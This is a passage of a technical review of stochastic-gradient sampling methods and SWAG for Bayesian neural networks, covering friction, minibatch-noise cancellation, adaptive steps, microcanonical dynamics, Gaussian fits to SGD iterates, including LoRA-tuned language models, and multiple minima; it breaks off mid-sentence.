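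Chen, Fox and Guestrin (2014), in *Stochastic Gradient Hamiltonian Monte Carlo*, added friction to drain this energy. They compare the noise to a random wind that blows a hockey puck about: on asphalt, friction keeps the puck from running far away. Their method, SGHMC, has the update

vₜ₊₁ = (1 − hγ) vₜ − hN ĝ(θₜ) + √(2γh) ξₜ, θₜ₊₁ = θₜ + h vₜ₊₁.

The friction γ removes energy, and the added noise ξₜ restores the right amount. Apart from the added noise, the update is SGD with momentum 1 − hγ and step size h²N. When hγ = 1, the momentum is zero and the update becomes SGLD with ε = 2h².

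With exact gradients and small steps, the stationary distribution of θ is the posterior for any γ. Minibatch noise adds to the noise that the friction balances, so the variance for one weight is again too large:

V ≈ (1/(Na)) · (1 + hN²c/(2γB)).

With h = 3.2 × 10⁻⁵ and γ = 64, the excess in the running example is 6.25%. If the noise level is known, the sampler can subtract it by using 60 instead of 64 in the added noise. *Can a Confident Prior Replace a Cold Posterior?* (2024) explains that the noise level is rarely known. Users therefore choose γ themselves and accept some bias.

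For one weight, momentum does not improve the tradeoff between bias and computation. The weight's autocorrelation time is 2γ/(hNa) steps, or 64 passes at these settings, the same as for SGLD with equal excess. The excess and the computation required both depend on h and γ only through the ratio h/γ, and their product is again c/a.

Momentum helps when the step size is limited by the steepest curvature rather than by minibatch noise. If the steepest curvature is 10,000 times the flattest, SGLD with exact gradients needs roughly 20,000 steps per sample in the flattest direction, while a well-tuned sampler with momentum needs about 400. Getting this speedup with minibatches requires large batches or control variates. Without them, the user has to raise the friction to control the noise, which makes SGHMC behave like SGLD.

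A thermostat adjusts the friction automatically. *Hamiltonian ABC* (2015) describes a 2014 method that does this with one extra variable. The friction rises when the velocities are larger than they should be and falls when they are smaller, so the user doesn't have to estimate the noise. A single friction value can correct for the average noise level, but not for differences in noise between weights.

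### Cancelling the noise over a pass

The calculations so far assume that minibatches are drawn independently. With shuffled data, the gradient errors largely cancel over a pass, as noted for one-pass averages. They still have some effect, because early errors act for longer than late ones.

Paulin, Whalley and colleagues (2025), in *Sampling from Bayesian Neural Network Posteriors with Symmetric Minibatch Splitting Langevin Dynamics*, reduce this remaining effect by reversing the order. Their sampler, SMS-UBU, splits the data at random into minibatches, goes through them once forwards and once backwards, and then draws a new split. Suppose three minibatches have gradient errors of 2, −1 and −1. Each error changes the velocity, so its effect on the position grows with the number of steps that remain. After one forward pass, the displacement is 2×2 − 1×1 − 1×0 = 3 units. After the backward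 pass as well, it is

2×5 − 1×4 − 1×3 − 1×2 − 1×1 + 2×0 = 0.

The cancellation is exact here only because the example ignores friction and changes in the gradient errors as the weights move.

Each UBU step has three parts, one for each letter. In the first U part, the weights move for half a time step under friction and added noise alone, which can be solved exactly. The B part then changes the velocity using one minibatch gradient, and a second U part covers the remaining half step. With full gradients, this symmetric order makes the bias proportional to h², where h is the time step. Independent minibatches raise the bias to order h, and the forward and backward sweep restores it to order h².

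Paulin and colleagues prove that the sampler's Wasserstein distance from the posterior is at most a constant times h²√D, where h is the step size and D is the number of weights. They assume that the loss on every minibatch is strongly convex and that its derivatives up to the third satisfy certain bounds. The constant depends on the number of minibatches. A separate bound for larger steps contains a term in √h, so the h² result describes the error as h becomes small.

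In a test of the bias of nine samplers on a one-dimensional Gaussian with two minibatches, SMS-UBU and a version of UBU that shuffled the minibatches performed about equally well. Both had a bias of order h², where h is the step size, while versions with independent minibatches had a bias of order h. SGHMC had a much larger bias and diverged at the largest step size. Using each minibatch once per pass mattered more in this test than reversing the order. In a logistic regression on 60,000 images of clothing, where all five samplers also used control variates, SMS-UBU had the best accuracy and calibration at the largest step sizes.

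Neural networks do not satisfy the convexity condition, so Paulin and colleagues change the target distribution. They average SGD iterates to get a centre θ₀, then multiply the posterior by exp(−‖θ − θ₀‖²/(2ρ²)) with ρ ≈ 0.14. This factor keeps the chain near θ₀ and limits the variance in flat directions to about 0.02, however little the data constrain those weights. On a small image network, the UBU samplers with this restriction gave better results than SGHMC without it, so we can't tell from this comparison how much of the improvement came from the sampler rather than the restriction.

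### How shuffling changes the stationary distribution

Shuffling has a large effect even on plain SGD. For one weight and small steps, the variance at the end of each pass is the variance with independent minibatches multiplied by

1 − (2/x) tanh(x/2), where x = ηaN/B.

In the running example with η = 0.008, x is 0.5 and the factor is 0.02. This step size gives the posterior variance of 0.001 with independent minibatches, but only 0.00002 with shuffling. At x = 10 the factor is 0.8, because the effect of the early minibatches on the weight fades before the pass ends and little cancellation remains. Tuning plain SGD with the earlier formulas therefore requires independently drawn minibatches, since with shuffling the iterates will move far too little.

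Adhikari, Kabakçıoğlu and colleagues (2023), in *Machine learning in and out of equilibrium*, derived the general result. The noise covariance per pass changes from (η²N²/B²)(C/N) to approximately

(1/12) (ηN/B)⁴ · JCJ/N.

The two factors of J suppress the noise of shuffled SGD in flat directions. If the model is correct and the steps are small, the variance of the iterates is therefore proportional to the square of the curvature. The posterior variance is inversely proportional to the curvature, so the iterates vary least in the directions where the data leave the weights most uncertain.

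Adhikari and colleagues checked the theory on a regression network with seven weights and a linear digit classifier with 490 weights. In both, shuffling reduced the covariance by about four orders of magnitude, and the theory's predictions agreed well with simulation. To first order in the step size, shuffling also makes the run behave as if the loss contained an extra penalty on large gradients of individual observations. This penalty can move the centre of the distribution away from the minimum.

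Their sampler, SGWORLD, uses the reduced noise. It runs SGD through one shuffled pass, adds Gaussian noise once at the end, and subtracts the estimated effect of the change in the loss. For a linear model with three weights, they calculated that the Kullback–Leibler divergence from the posterior falls as the sixth power of the step size, compared with the second power for SGLD. Without the correction to the loss, SGWORLD was only slightly better than SGLD.

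The sixth power comes from a continuous-time formula that leaves out the error of adding all the noise at once. In the running example, a pass at ε = 1.6 × 10⁻⁵ removes about 39% of the weight's distance from the minimum, and the correction to the loss removes another 12% of the starting distance. Because the noise is added only once per pass, the variance at the end of a pass is about a third too large. Without the correction it would be about 60% too large, and with SGLD it is 100% too large. For small steps, SGWORLD's error is proportional to the step size, so the divergence in an actual run should fall only as the second power of the step size.

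In this example, adding the noise at every step of a shuffled pass avoids most of the problem. The variance at the end of each pass is 0.00102, and an independent sample still takes 4 passes. But estimating a mean is an easy case, because shuffling does not shift the centre. The correction may be necessary for other losses, and Adhikari and colleagues have no efficient way to compute it for a large network.

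### Adapting the step size

A fixed step size has to be small enough for the steepest region that the chain visits, which makes it inefficient elsewhere. Many samplers therefore take smaller steps where gradients are large, as optimisers such as Adam do. A step size that depends on position changes the stationary distribution, because the chain spends more iterations where its steps are small. If two regions have equal posterior probability but the step size is 1 in the first and 0.1 in the second, about 91% of the iterates will be in the second.

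A correction term in the update can prevent this, but it contains derivatives of the step-size rule and is expensive for a matrix of step sizes. Rajpal, Leimkuhler and Jiang (2025), in *Adaptive Stepsizing for Stochastic Gradient Langevin Dynamics in Bayesian Neural Networks*, weight the samples instead. Their method, SA-SGLD, keeps a running average ζ of the squared gradient norm and sets the step size to

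Δt = m (ζʳ + M/m) / (ζʳ + 1) · Δτ,

where Δτ is a base step size and r controls how sharply the step responds. The step size approaches MΔτ when gradients are small and mΔτ when they are large. To estimate the mean of a quantity f, one computes Σ Δtₖ f(θₖ) / Σ Δtₖ. In the example with two regions, these weights restore the equal probabilities.

Rajpal and colleagues prove that the weighted average has a bias proportional to the base step size, the same order as for SGLD. The weighting removes the distortion from changing the step size but leaves the minibatch noise, which also affects the adaptation. At the posterior width in the running example, the squared full gradient of N·L averages 1,000 and the squared minibatch noise averages 250,000, so ζ mostly measures the noise.

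Rajpal and colleagues compared SGLD and SA-SGLD on handwritten digits, using a fully connected three-layer network and minibatches of 100. With a Gaussian prior, the negative log likelihood on test data was 0.192 for SGLD and 0.193 for SA-SGLD. A horseshoe prior, which pulls most weights strongly towards zero but allows a few to be large, produces narrow regions with high curvature. With this prior, SA-SGLD did slightly better, scoring 0.080 (standard deviation 0.003) compared with 0.086 (standard deviation 0.004) for SGLD. SA-SGLD also remained stable at average step sizes at which SGLD diverged. However, their formula for the network's predictions is an unweighted mean, so the experiment may not have tested the weighting that the theorem depends on.

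### Moving at constant speed

Sommer, Diao and colleagues (2026), in *Can Microcanonical Langevin Dynamics Leverage Mini-Batch Gradient Noise?*, use minibatch noise as the only source of randomness. They start from a full-gradient sampler in which the weights always move at the same speed:

dθ = u dt,

du = (I − uuᵀ) ( ∇log p(θ | 𝒟)/(D − 1) dt + κ dW ).

The unit vector u is the direction of travel. The matrix I − uuᵀ removes the component of any push along u, so the gradient and the noise can change the direction of motion but not its speed. The name microcanonical comes from physics, where it describes systems with a fixed total energy. The method needs at least two weights because a single weight has no direction to turn towards, so it does not apply to the one-weight running example.

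The posterior is stationary because two effects cancel. If the weights follow the posterior and all directions are equally likely, motion along u moves probability between regions at a rate proportional to u · ∇log p. The gradient also turns trajectories towards regions of higher density, which concentrates their directions. Dividing the gradient by D − 1 makes the two rates equal.

Noise of equal strength in every direction does not disturb this balance, because it only mixes directions that are already equally likely. The sampler therefore needs no friction to offset it, whatever its strength κ. In SGLD and SGHMC, by contrast, extra noise widens the distribution. Given this property, Sommer and colleagues drop the added noise and replace the full gradient with a minibatch gradient.

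The variance of real minibatch noise differs by direction, which causes a bias. For example, if two weights have noise variances of 4 and ¼ and no gradient, their direction of travel is 16 times as likely to lie along the noisy axis as along the quiet one. Noise along the direction of motion has no effect, so only the weak noise can turn the weights when they travel along the noisy axis, while the strong noise quickly turns them away from the quiet axis. Sommer and colleagues prove in continuous time that any stationary distribution under such direction-dependent noise differs from the posterior.

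A preconditioner can equalise the noise. If the noise covariance is V = LLᵀ, the change of variables θ′ = Lᵀθ turns the covariance of the gradient noise into the identity. The full matrix is too large for a network, so the practical version keeps a running mean and standard deviation of each weight's gradient and rescales the weight by that standard deviation. Some bias remains because this version ignores correlations between weights and omits the correction that a position-dependent preconditioner requires.

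Sommer and colleagues tested the samplers on three ten-dimensional distributions with known moments, adding artificial gradient noise that was larger on average than the gradient. They measured the squared error of the estimated mean of θ², divided by the variance of θ². The results below are for a Gaussian whose width differs greatly between directions.

| Gradient noise | Microcanonical | Microcanonical, preconditioned | SGLD | SGHMC |
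|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal in all directions | 0.003 | 0.006 | 0.033 | 0.095 |
| Different for each weight | 0.245 | 0.038 | 0.184 | 0.186 |
| Correlated between weights | 0.502 | 0.055 | 0.189 | 0.235 |
| Changing with position | 0.157 | 0.093 | 0.328 | 0.331 |

For a Gaussian centred at zero, errors of 0.502, 0.189 and 0.055 correspond to variance errors of about 100%, 61% and 33%. Preconditioning clearly improves the results when the noise is correlated, but the remaining error is large compared with the full-gradient sampler's error of roughly 1%.

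Results on the other two distributions, a curved valley and a funnel, were similar, with some exceptions. With correlated noise in the valley, the preconditioned sampler barely improved on SGLD; its error was 0.070, compared with 0.074 for SGLD. When the noise in the valley changed with position, the version without preconditioning was slightly better. All these tests used Gaussian noise. In further tests, strongly non-Gaussian noise made the preconditioned sampler worse.

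The second set of tests used regression networks with three hidden layers of 16 neurons, on data sets of aerofoil noise, bicycle rentals and building energy use. Each method ran ten chains from separately trained networks. SGHMC had its own diagonal preconditioner in this comparison. The table gives the log predictive density after equal numbers of passes through the data.

| Sampler | Aerofoil | Bicycles | Energy |
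|---|---|---|---|
| Microcanonical, full gradient | 0.665 | 0.226 | 2.204 |
| Microcanonical, minibatch, preconditioned | 0.633 | 0.221 | 2.018 |
| Microcanonical, minibatch | 0.497 | 0.167 | 1.287 |
| SGHMC | 0.177 | 0.145 | 1.063 |

The preconditioned sampler nearly matches the full-gradient one on the first two data sets. On the energy data, a difference of 0.19 remains, several times the standard deviation across data splits, and the typical predicted density is 17% lower. Sommer and colleagues nevertheless write that the sampler closes the gap entirely. With equal numbers of steps, and therefore fewer passes, the gaps were wider on all three data sets. These scores measure prediction quality, so they are only indirect evidence that the samples follow the posterior.

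The sampler is sensitive to its step size, and fixed step sizes failed on larger networks. Sommer and colleagues therefore added a tuner that monitors the energy error of each step,

ΔE = Δlog p − (D − 1) log(cosh δ + e · u sinh δ), with δ = h‖∇log p‖/(D − 1),

where h is the step size and e is the unit vector along ∇log p. For small steps the second term is about h u · ∇log p, the change in log density that the slope predicts. The energy error is therefore the difference between the actual change and the predicted one. The tuner works as follows.

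1. It keeps a running mean μ and standard deviation σ of |ΔE|, and fits a Gamma distribution with shape (μ/σ)² and scale σ²/μ.
2. If |ΔE| exceeds the 98% quantile of this distribution, it returns the weights to their previous position and sets the velocity to zero.
3. It raises the step size by 2% if |ΔE| is in the lowest 3.3% of the distribution and lowers it by 2% if |ΔE| is in the highest 6.7%.

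The paper swaps the shape and scale and reverses the sign of e, so its formulas need correcting before they are implemented. The third rule favours smaller steps. If the Gamma distribution fitted the errors perfectly as they changed, decreases would be twice as frequent as increases and the step size would keep shrinking, but Sommer and colleagues report that the step size settles quickly in practice.

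The rejection rule prevents failures but lacks the guarantee of a Metropolis–Hastings test, because it discards the largest errors without considering the probabilities involved. With the tuner, the sampler also ran on image and language networks with up to 22 million weights.

### Comparing the samplers

No experiment compares all these methods under the same conditions. Control variates have the strongest theoretical case when a model has a reliable minimum and its gradients stay similar near that minimum. For a network that already trains on shuffled data, SMS-UBU controls minibatch noise best among the methods that use one minibatch gradient per step, although its guarantee covers only convex losses. The microcanonical sampler has the better results on small regression networks, but its bias at a finite step size is unknown. In the table, r is the fraction by which the variance exceeds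 the posterior variance.

| Sampler | Noise source | Bias at a fixed step size | Settings to tune | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SGLD | Added noise and minibatches | Variance too large, by a fraction proportional to ε | ε, batch size | c/(ar) passes per sample for one weight; 64 passes for 6% excess in the running example |
| SGLD with control variates | Added noise; little minibatch noise near θ̂ | Mostly from finite steps | ε, batch size, reference weights | Two gradients per observation, plus a full pass at the start; under a third of a pass per sample in the running example |
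| SGHMC | Added noise and minibatches, with friction | Variance too large, by a fraction proportional to h/γ | h, γ, batch size | As SGLD when minibatch noise limits the step size; stores a velocity |
| SMS-UBU | Added noise; minibatch noise largely cancels over two passes | Proportional to h² for convex losses and small steps | h, γ, batch size; ρ for networks | One minibatch gradient per step; stores a velocity |
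| SGWORLD | Added noise once per pass; minibatch noise largely cancels | Variance error proportional to ε in the running example | ε, batch size | Needs a correction with no efficient method for large networks |
| SA-SGLD | Added noise and minibatches | Proportional to the base step size, if samples are weighted | Δτ, m, M, r (exponent), memory of ζ | About the same per step as SGLD |
| Microcanonical, preconditioned | Minibatches only | No finite-step bound; some bias remains if noise differs by direction | Initial step size, batch size | One minibatch gradient per integrator stage; stores a velocity and two running averages |

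## Storing iterates and turning them into predictions

Plain SGD and the samplers that modify it produce a long sequence of weights. To make predictions from that sequence, one has to decide which iterates to keep and whether to store them individually or as a summary such as a Gaussian.

### Recording the run

The basic procedure has five steps.

1. Train the network in the usual way until the loss stops falling.
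2. Continue training with a constant step size, matched to a target covariance where J and C are known well enough.
3. Let the run continue for at least one autocorrelation time without recording anything.
4. Save a copy of the weights at regular intervals.
5. For a new input, compute the prediction of every saved copy and average the predicted probabilities.

A trained network starts near the centre of the stationary distribution, so its first iterates lie too close together. If the running example starts exactly at the minimum with η = 0.008 and B = 16, the variance reaches 63% of its final value after one pass through the data and 98% after four.

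The autocorrelation time, about 250 steps at this step size, determines a sensible saving interval. The table is for a run of 250,000 steps and a network with 10 million weights. At four bytes per weight, one copy takes 40 megabytes, so 1,000 copies take 40 gigabytes.

| Steps between copies | Copies | Storage | Equivalent independent samples |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 250,000 | 10 TB | 1,000 |
| 62.5 (one pass) | 4,000 | 160 GB | 980 |
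| 250 | 1,000 | 40 GB | 760 |
| 750 | 333 | 13 GB | 330 |

Saving iterates more often than about four times per autocorrelation time gains almost nothing. A network has many autocorrelation times, one for each direction in weight space, and the slowest directions may not affect any prediction. A practical way to choose the saving interval is to log predictions on a few dozen held-out inputs during the run and base the interval on their longest autocorrelation time.

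Sommer and Rügamer recommend saving most or all samples to disk and condensing them later, except for extremely large networks. They argue that the best subset depends on how the samples will be used, because estimating a mean takes fewer samples than estimating the probability of a rare outcome. Writing to disk in the background hardly slows the sampler.

If the network predicts a number, the saved copies give a mean and a spread. Morimoto, Fukami and colleagues (2021), in *Assessments of epistemic uncertainty using Gaussian stochastic weight averaging for fluid-flow regression*, use the standard deviation of the sampled outputs as a confidence interval for reconstructed flow fields. This interval covers only the uncertainty about the weights. In the running example, a 95% interval from iterates with the sandwich variance extends 0.124 to each side and would contain about 5% of new observations,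 whose standard deviation is 2. An interval for outcomes must include the noise:

Var(y | x) ≈ (1/M) Σₘ σ²(x, θₘ) + (1/M) Σₘ (ŷ(x, θₘ) − ȳ(x))²,

where σ² is the noise variance under the m-th set of weights, ŷ its predicted mean and ȳ the average of these means.

### Fitting a Gaussian to the iterates

The cheapest summary of a run is the average of its saved weights,

θ_SWA = (1/T) Σᵢ θᵢ.

Stochastic weight averaging (SWA), a method from 2018, averages the weights from different points in training. Maddox and colleagues repeat its inventors' argument that ordinary training tends to stop at the edge of the region of good weights, while the average lies closer to the middle and so tolerates differences between training and test data better. However, the average is a single network and contains no information about uncertainty.

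Maddox and colleagues added a covariance and called the result SWA-Gaussian, or SWAG. It needs three running records:

- the mean of the weights, θ̄;
- the mean of their squares, taken separately for each weight, which gives the diagonal variance Σ_diag = diag(mean of θ² − θ̄²);
- a matrix D̂ whose columns are the last K deviations, Dᵢ = θᵢ − θ̄ᵢ, where θ̄ᵢ is the running mean when iterate i arrives.

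The deviations give a second estimate of the covariance, Σ_low = D̂D̂ᵀ/(K − 1), which includes the relationships between weights. SWAG combines the two estimates in the Gaussian

N(θ_SWA, ½(Σ_diag + Σ_low)).

Drawing a sample does not require forming the covariance matrix. With independent standard normal vectors z₁, of length D (the number of weights), and z₂, of length K,

θ̃ = θ_SWA + (1/√2) Σ_diag^(1/2) z₁ + (1/√(2(K − 1))) D̂ z₂.

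SWAG's main experiments use K = 20, which means storing 22 vectors, each with one entry per network weight. For 10 million weights, these vectors take up 0.88 gigabytes, compared with 40 gigabytes for a thousand copies of the network.

Suppose a network has two weights and the run saves three iterates.

| Iterate | Running mean | Deviation |
|---|---|---|
| (0, 1) | (0, 1) | (0, 0) |
| (2, 3) | (1, 2) | (1, 1) |
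| (4, 2) | (2, 2) | (2, 0) |

The centre is (2, 2). The mean squares are 20/3 and 14/3, so the diagonal variances are 20/3 − 4 = 2.67 and 14/3 − 4 = 0.67. With K = 3, Σ_low has variances of 2.5 and 0.5 and a covariance of 0.5. Averaging the diagonal matrix and Σ_low gives variances of 2.58 and 0.58 and a covariance of 0.25. If the random draws are z₁ = (1, −1) and z₂ = (0, 1, −0.5), the diagonal part moves the weights by (1.15, −0.58) and the deviation part moves them by (0, 0.5), so the sampled weights are (3.15, 1.92).

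The ordinary sample covariance matrix of these three iterates has variances of 4 and 1 and a covariance of 1. SWAG's variances are smaller partly because it measures deviations from a running mean that moves with the iterates. This error shrinks over a long run. *Evaluating Bayesian deep learning for robust biomedical time-series classification under distribution shift* (Sørensen, Richter and colleagues, 2026) avoids it by subtracting the mean of the last K iterates instead.

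The factor of one half keeps the variance of each weight correct, because both matrices contain it, but always halves the covariances, which only Σ_low contains. For example, if two weights each have variance 1 and their correlation is 0.9, their sum has variance 3.8 and their difference has variance 0.2. Under SWAG, these become 2.9 and 1.1. Halving the covariances thus shifts variance from the directions in which the iterates varied most to those in which they varied least.

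Networks with batch normalisation rescale each unit's activations by a mean and a variance, which they estimate from minibatches during training and store for later use. A newly sampled set of weights produces different activations, so the stored values do not fit it. Maddox and colleagues therefore recompute the statistics on training data for each sampled set of weights, and found that this clearly improved the predictions of a WideResNet, a standard image network. On ImageNet they used a random 10% of the training images for each set, so recomputing the statistics for 30 sets takes as much computation as three forward passes over the full training data.

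### How SWAG did on image classification

Maddox and colleagues tested SWAG in 2019 on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, collections of small photographs in 10 and 100 classes, and on ImageNet, which has 1,000 classes. On CIFAR they trained for 300 passes and saved the weights once per pass after the first 160. On ImageNet they started from trained networks and ran SGD for 10 more passes, saving four times per pass. They drew 30 samples for each prediction. The table gives the log loss (minus the log predictive density), so lower is better.

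| Method | CIFAR-10, WideResNet | CIFAR-100, VGG-16 | CIFAR-100, WideResNet | ImageNet, DenseNet-161 | ImageNet, ResNet-152 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary SGD | 0.129 | 1.731 | 0.796 | 0.909 | 0.872 |
| Average over saved iterates' predictions | 0.186 | 0.898 | 0.766 | – | – |
| SWA | 0.108 | 1.278 | 0.668 | 0.866 | 0.868 |
| SWA with temperature scaling | 0.106 | 1.039 | 0.613 | 0.836 | 0.823 |
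| SWAG, diagonal variance only | 0.108 | 1.016 | 0.615 | 0.856 | 0.858 |
| SWAG | 0.112 | 0.948 | 0.608 | 0.830 | 0.821 |

For the WideResNet on CIFAR-100, averaging the weights accounts for two thirds of SWAG's improvement over ordinary SGD. Temperature scaling nearly matches SWAG's score and needs only one network at prediction time. It divides the network's outputs by one constant, fitted to held-out data, before converting them to probabilities. SWAG's accuracy was 82.2%, compared with 82.4% for SWA and 80.8% for SGD, so sampling improved the predicted probabilities but not the choice of class.

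As the second row shows, the basic procedure of averaging the saved iterates' predictions did worse on CIFAR-10 than using one ordinary network, probably because the high step size had kept every iterate at a raised loss. It's less clear why samples from a Gaussian fitted to the same iterates did better. The iterates may have varied most in directions where the loss rises, and halving the covariances may have reduced this movement. On VGG-16, however, the saved iterates did better than SWAG.

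SWAG had a larger advantage when the test images came from another source. On STL-10, the WideResNet trained on CIFAR-10 had a log loss of 0.871 with SWAG and 0.971 with temperature scaling. One of the ten STL-10 classes, monkeys, is not in CIFAR-10. If the log loss includes the monkey images, part of SWAG's advantage comes from lower confidence on images that neither method could have classified correctly.

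Maddox and colleagues also compared SWAG with deep ensembles, using another network on CIFAR-100. SWAG had a log loss of 0.660 from one training run, compared with 0.692 for an ensemble of three separately trained networks and 0.648 for an ensemble of five.

### Later comparisons

More recent comparisons are less favourable to SWAG. Sørensen and colleagues trained two kinds of network to recognise sleep stages in mouse recordings, and tested nine methods on five groups of animals that differed from the training data in laboratory, genotype or species. Methods that combine several minima outperformed SWAG and the others that stay near one minimum. *Singular Bayesian Neural Networks* (2026) reports that SWAG was competitive on some measures but that a deep ensemble did better on the main predictive ones. In its regression test on Beijing data, SWAG's stored state was about 3.6 times as large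 as the ensemble's. *A Tale of Two Variances* (2026) left SWAG out of its main analysis because some runs on small training sets yielded too few saved iterates for a reliable fit.

Yadav, Adebiyi and Zhang (2026), in *Calibrating Scientific Foundation Models with Inference-Time Stochastic Attention*, applied SWAG to ClimaX, a weather model with 108 million weights. Collecting the iterates took 28.6 hours on one GPU. They drew 19 forecasts for each case and recorded the rank of the actual outcome among them. If the uncertainty estimates are correct, every rank is equally likely and their error measure is zero. SWAG's error was 0.225, exactly the value that would result if half the outcomes fell above all 19 forecasts and half fell below them all, so the sampled forecasts must have been almost identical.

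The sampled forecasts contain no outcome noise, so even samples from the exact posterior in the running example would fail this test. The result therefore does not show that SWAG misjudged the uncertainty about the weights. Yadav and colleagues also scaled up the forecasts' deviations from their mean by a factor fitted to held-out outcomes, which reduced the error to 0.068. The wider spread then represents both noise and weight uncertainty.

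### Fine-tuned language models

Large language models have too many weights for most users to store many copies, but fine-tuning often trains far fewer. Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) freezes a weight matrix W and trains a correction BA, the product of two thin matrices. If W has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns and the inner dimension is 8, B and A together have 65,536 weights, compared with 16.8 million in W. SWAG can then fit its Gaussian to the iterates of B and A alone.

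Onal, Flöge and colleagues (2024), in *Gaussian Stochastic Weight Averaging for Bayesian Low-Rank Adaptation of Large Language Models*, did this with LLaMA-2-7B, which has 7 billion weights. They held the step size at half its peak value from the initial fine-tuning and drew 15 samples. The models in the table were trained on OpenBookQA, a set of multiple-choice science questions, and tested on the same kind of question and on law questions. The table also includes figures from an earlier paper for the Laplace approximation, a Gaussian whose covariance comes from the curvature of the loss.

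| Method | Science, accuracy | Science, log loss | Law, accuracy | Law, log loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One fine-tuned network | 77.9% | 0.68 | 34.4% | 1.40 |
| Ensemble of five | 78.0% | 0.68 | 34.0% | 1.40 |
| SWA | 81.2% | 1.00 | 40.4% | 2.39 |
| SWAG | 81.9% | 0.60 | 40.1% | 1.64 |
| Laplace approximation | 78.9% | 0.65 | 37.3% | 1.74 |

On the science questions, averaging the weights raised accuracy but made the model overconfident, and sampling corrected this. On the law questions, SWAG was still overconfident. Its negative log-likelihood was worse than the 1.39 obtained by giving each of the four answers a probability of 25%. Onal and colleagues describe the method as more robust to unfamiliar data, but here that is true only of its accuracy, not its predicted probabilities.

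In *Bayesian Low-Rank Posteriors for Scalable Membership Inference*, Nguyen, Cinà and colleagues (2026) checked SWAG against retraining. They fine-tuned Qwen2-VL, a model that handles images and text, to answer questions about business documents. For each question, they computed a score from the probability of the correct answer, then compared the scores from SWAG samples with those from four separately trained adapters. The average scores agreed closely (rank correlation 0.93), but SWAG's scores varied too little. The paper writes SWAG's covariance as κ(Σ_diag + Σ_low), where κ = ½ gives the original formula. The spreads matched at κ = 10, which makes the covariance 20 times as large as in the original. Four adapters give only a rough estimate of the spread, but that is unlikely to explain a factor of 20 by itself.

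Other work samples different parts of a language model. *Bayesian Mixture-of-Experts* (2025) applies SWAG to the router, which selects the subnetworks that process each piece of text. Sommer and Rügamer cite a 2025 experiment that used SGHMC to sample 218 million of the 8 billion weights in a Llama 3 model. The sampled model would be more uncertain about an unfamiliar text than a familiar one 95% of the time, compared with 80% for SGD. Its loss on English text rose from 4.20 to 4.40.

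### What SWAG leaves out

SWAG measures the spread of a run's iterates without correcting it, so the width of its distribution depends on the step size, which users usually choose for accuracy. Maddox and colleagues acknowledge this and suggest choosing the step size by the log loss on held-out data. This criterion can be very weak. In the running example with the correct noise variance, raising the step size from 0.01 to 0.1 makes the variance of the iterates about ten times as large but raises the predicted variance of a new observation only from 4.001 to 4.013, a difference that held-out data could hardly detect. When they tested different scales for the covariance, factors of 0.5 and 0.25 gave the best predictions, although one is twice the other.

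Saving once per pass may narrow the Gaussian further. With shuffled data, the gradient noise largely cancels by the end of each pass. In the running example at η = 0.008, the variance is about ten times smaller at the end of a pass than in the middle. This may help explain why SWAG varied too little in some later tests, though none of them isolates the effect. Drawing minibatches independently while recording iterates removes the problem.

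SWAG also describes only the region around a single minimum, which the review *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning* (2026) lists among SWAG's main drawbacks.

Maddox and colleagues argue that the fitted Gaussian has the right shape in the region SGD explores, even though they found that the assumptions of the Gaussian theory fail in deep networks. They plotted an image network's training loss along the main directions of SWAG's covariance. The loss rose more slowly in directions where SWAG had a larger variance, and its contours lined up with the fitted Gaussian. This supports the Gaussian's relative widths in a few directions but not its overall scale. They expect SWAG to underestimate the variance in random directions, because the training run stays in a small subspace of the weights.

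### Making predictions cheaper

Each sampled network has to process every new input. According to Sommer and Rügamer, predictions from recent sampling methods can take up to 1,000 times as long as predictions from one network, even when ten processor cores share the work.

The simplest way to reduce the work is to use fewer samples. On the earlier day with the unusual pressure pattern, where half the weights forecast 90% and half 10%, the average of M independent samples has a standard error of 0.4/√M, which is 7 percentage points with 30 samples and 1.3 points with 1,000. On a day when all the weights give the same forecast, one sample is enough. For a WideResNet on CIFAR-100, Maddox and colleagues found that about three SWAG samples were enough to match SWA's log loss, but accuracy took about 30 to stabilize.

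Another option is to repeat only part of the calculation. With a sampled router, *Bayesian Mixture-of-Experts* averages the routing probabilities over the samples, so only the small router has to run repeatedly. Sampling adapters saves less computation, because each sampled adapter changes the activations throughout the model and requires a full prediction.

*Accelerated Execution of Bayesian Neural Networks using a Single Probabilistic Forward Pass* (2025) replaces repeated sampling with one pass that carries means and variances through the network. For a unit with fixed inputs xᵢ and independent weights of mean μᵢ and variance σᵢ², the output has mean Σμᵢxᵢ and variance Σσᵢ²xᵢ². Later layers need approximations because their inputs are random. This scheme can use SWAG's diagonal variances but not its covariances, because it treats the weights as independent.

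Distillation compresses the samples after the run. Sommer and Rügamer mainly have in mind a smaller, more informative set of samples, possibly with unequal weights, and they consider the problem underexplored. A more drastic version trains one new network q to reproduce the predictive average p̄ by minimising

−Σₓ Σ_y p̄(y | x) log q(y | x).

The new network takes no more computation to run than an ordinary one of the same size, but it learns only the samples' average prediction, so its output doesn't show how much they disagree. Keeping that information requires a second output trained to predict the variance between the samples' predictions. The training inputs must also include cases on which the samples disagree, since otherwise the network has no examples of disagreement to learn from.

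## Covering more than one minimum

A sampler that starts near one minimum and stays there can measure only how much the weights may vary around that minimum. Suppose that, on the earlier day with the unusual pressure pattern, the weights that forecast a 90% chance of rain lie around one minimum and those that forecast 10% lie around another. Every sample from a run that stays near the first minimum forecasts 90%, so saving more iterates would not reveal the 10% forecasts.

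Two minima that both fit the training data give similar predictions for inputs similar to those data. Their predictions can differ far from the data, so a sampler confined to one minimum is most likely to be overconfident there. More data reduce this disagreement only if they favour one of the minima. Covering minima that differ only in the order of the hidden units doesn't improve the uncertainty estimate, because their predictions are identical.

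Zhang, Li and colleagues (2019), in *Cyclical Stochastic Gradient MCMC for Bayesian Deep Learning*, tested this on small networks trained to recognise handwritten digits. They showed the networks pictures of letters, for which every answer is wrong and the ideal forecast gives all ten digits equal probability. Samplers that covered several minima made the fewest confident predictions, followed by samplers near one minimum and then ordinary training. A network that gave low-confidence predictions for every image would also do well on this test, but in other experiments the samplers that covered several minima had lower error on the kinds of images used in training.

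### Where a long run spends its time

In principle, a single run of constant-step SGD eventually crosses from one minimum to another. In *What Is the Long-Run Distribution of Stochastic Gradient Descent?* (2024), Azizian, Iutzeler and colleagues calculated how such a run divides its time among minima when the step size is small. They used large-deviations theory, which estimates the probabilities of rare events.

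Their starting point is the occupation measure, the expected fraction of the first n iterates that fall in a region A:

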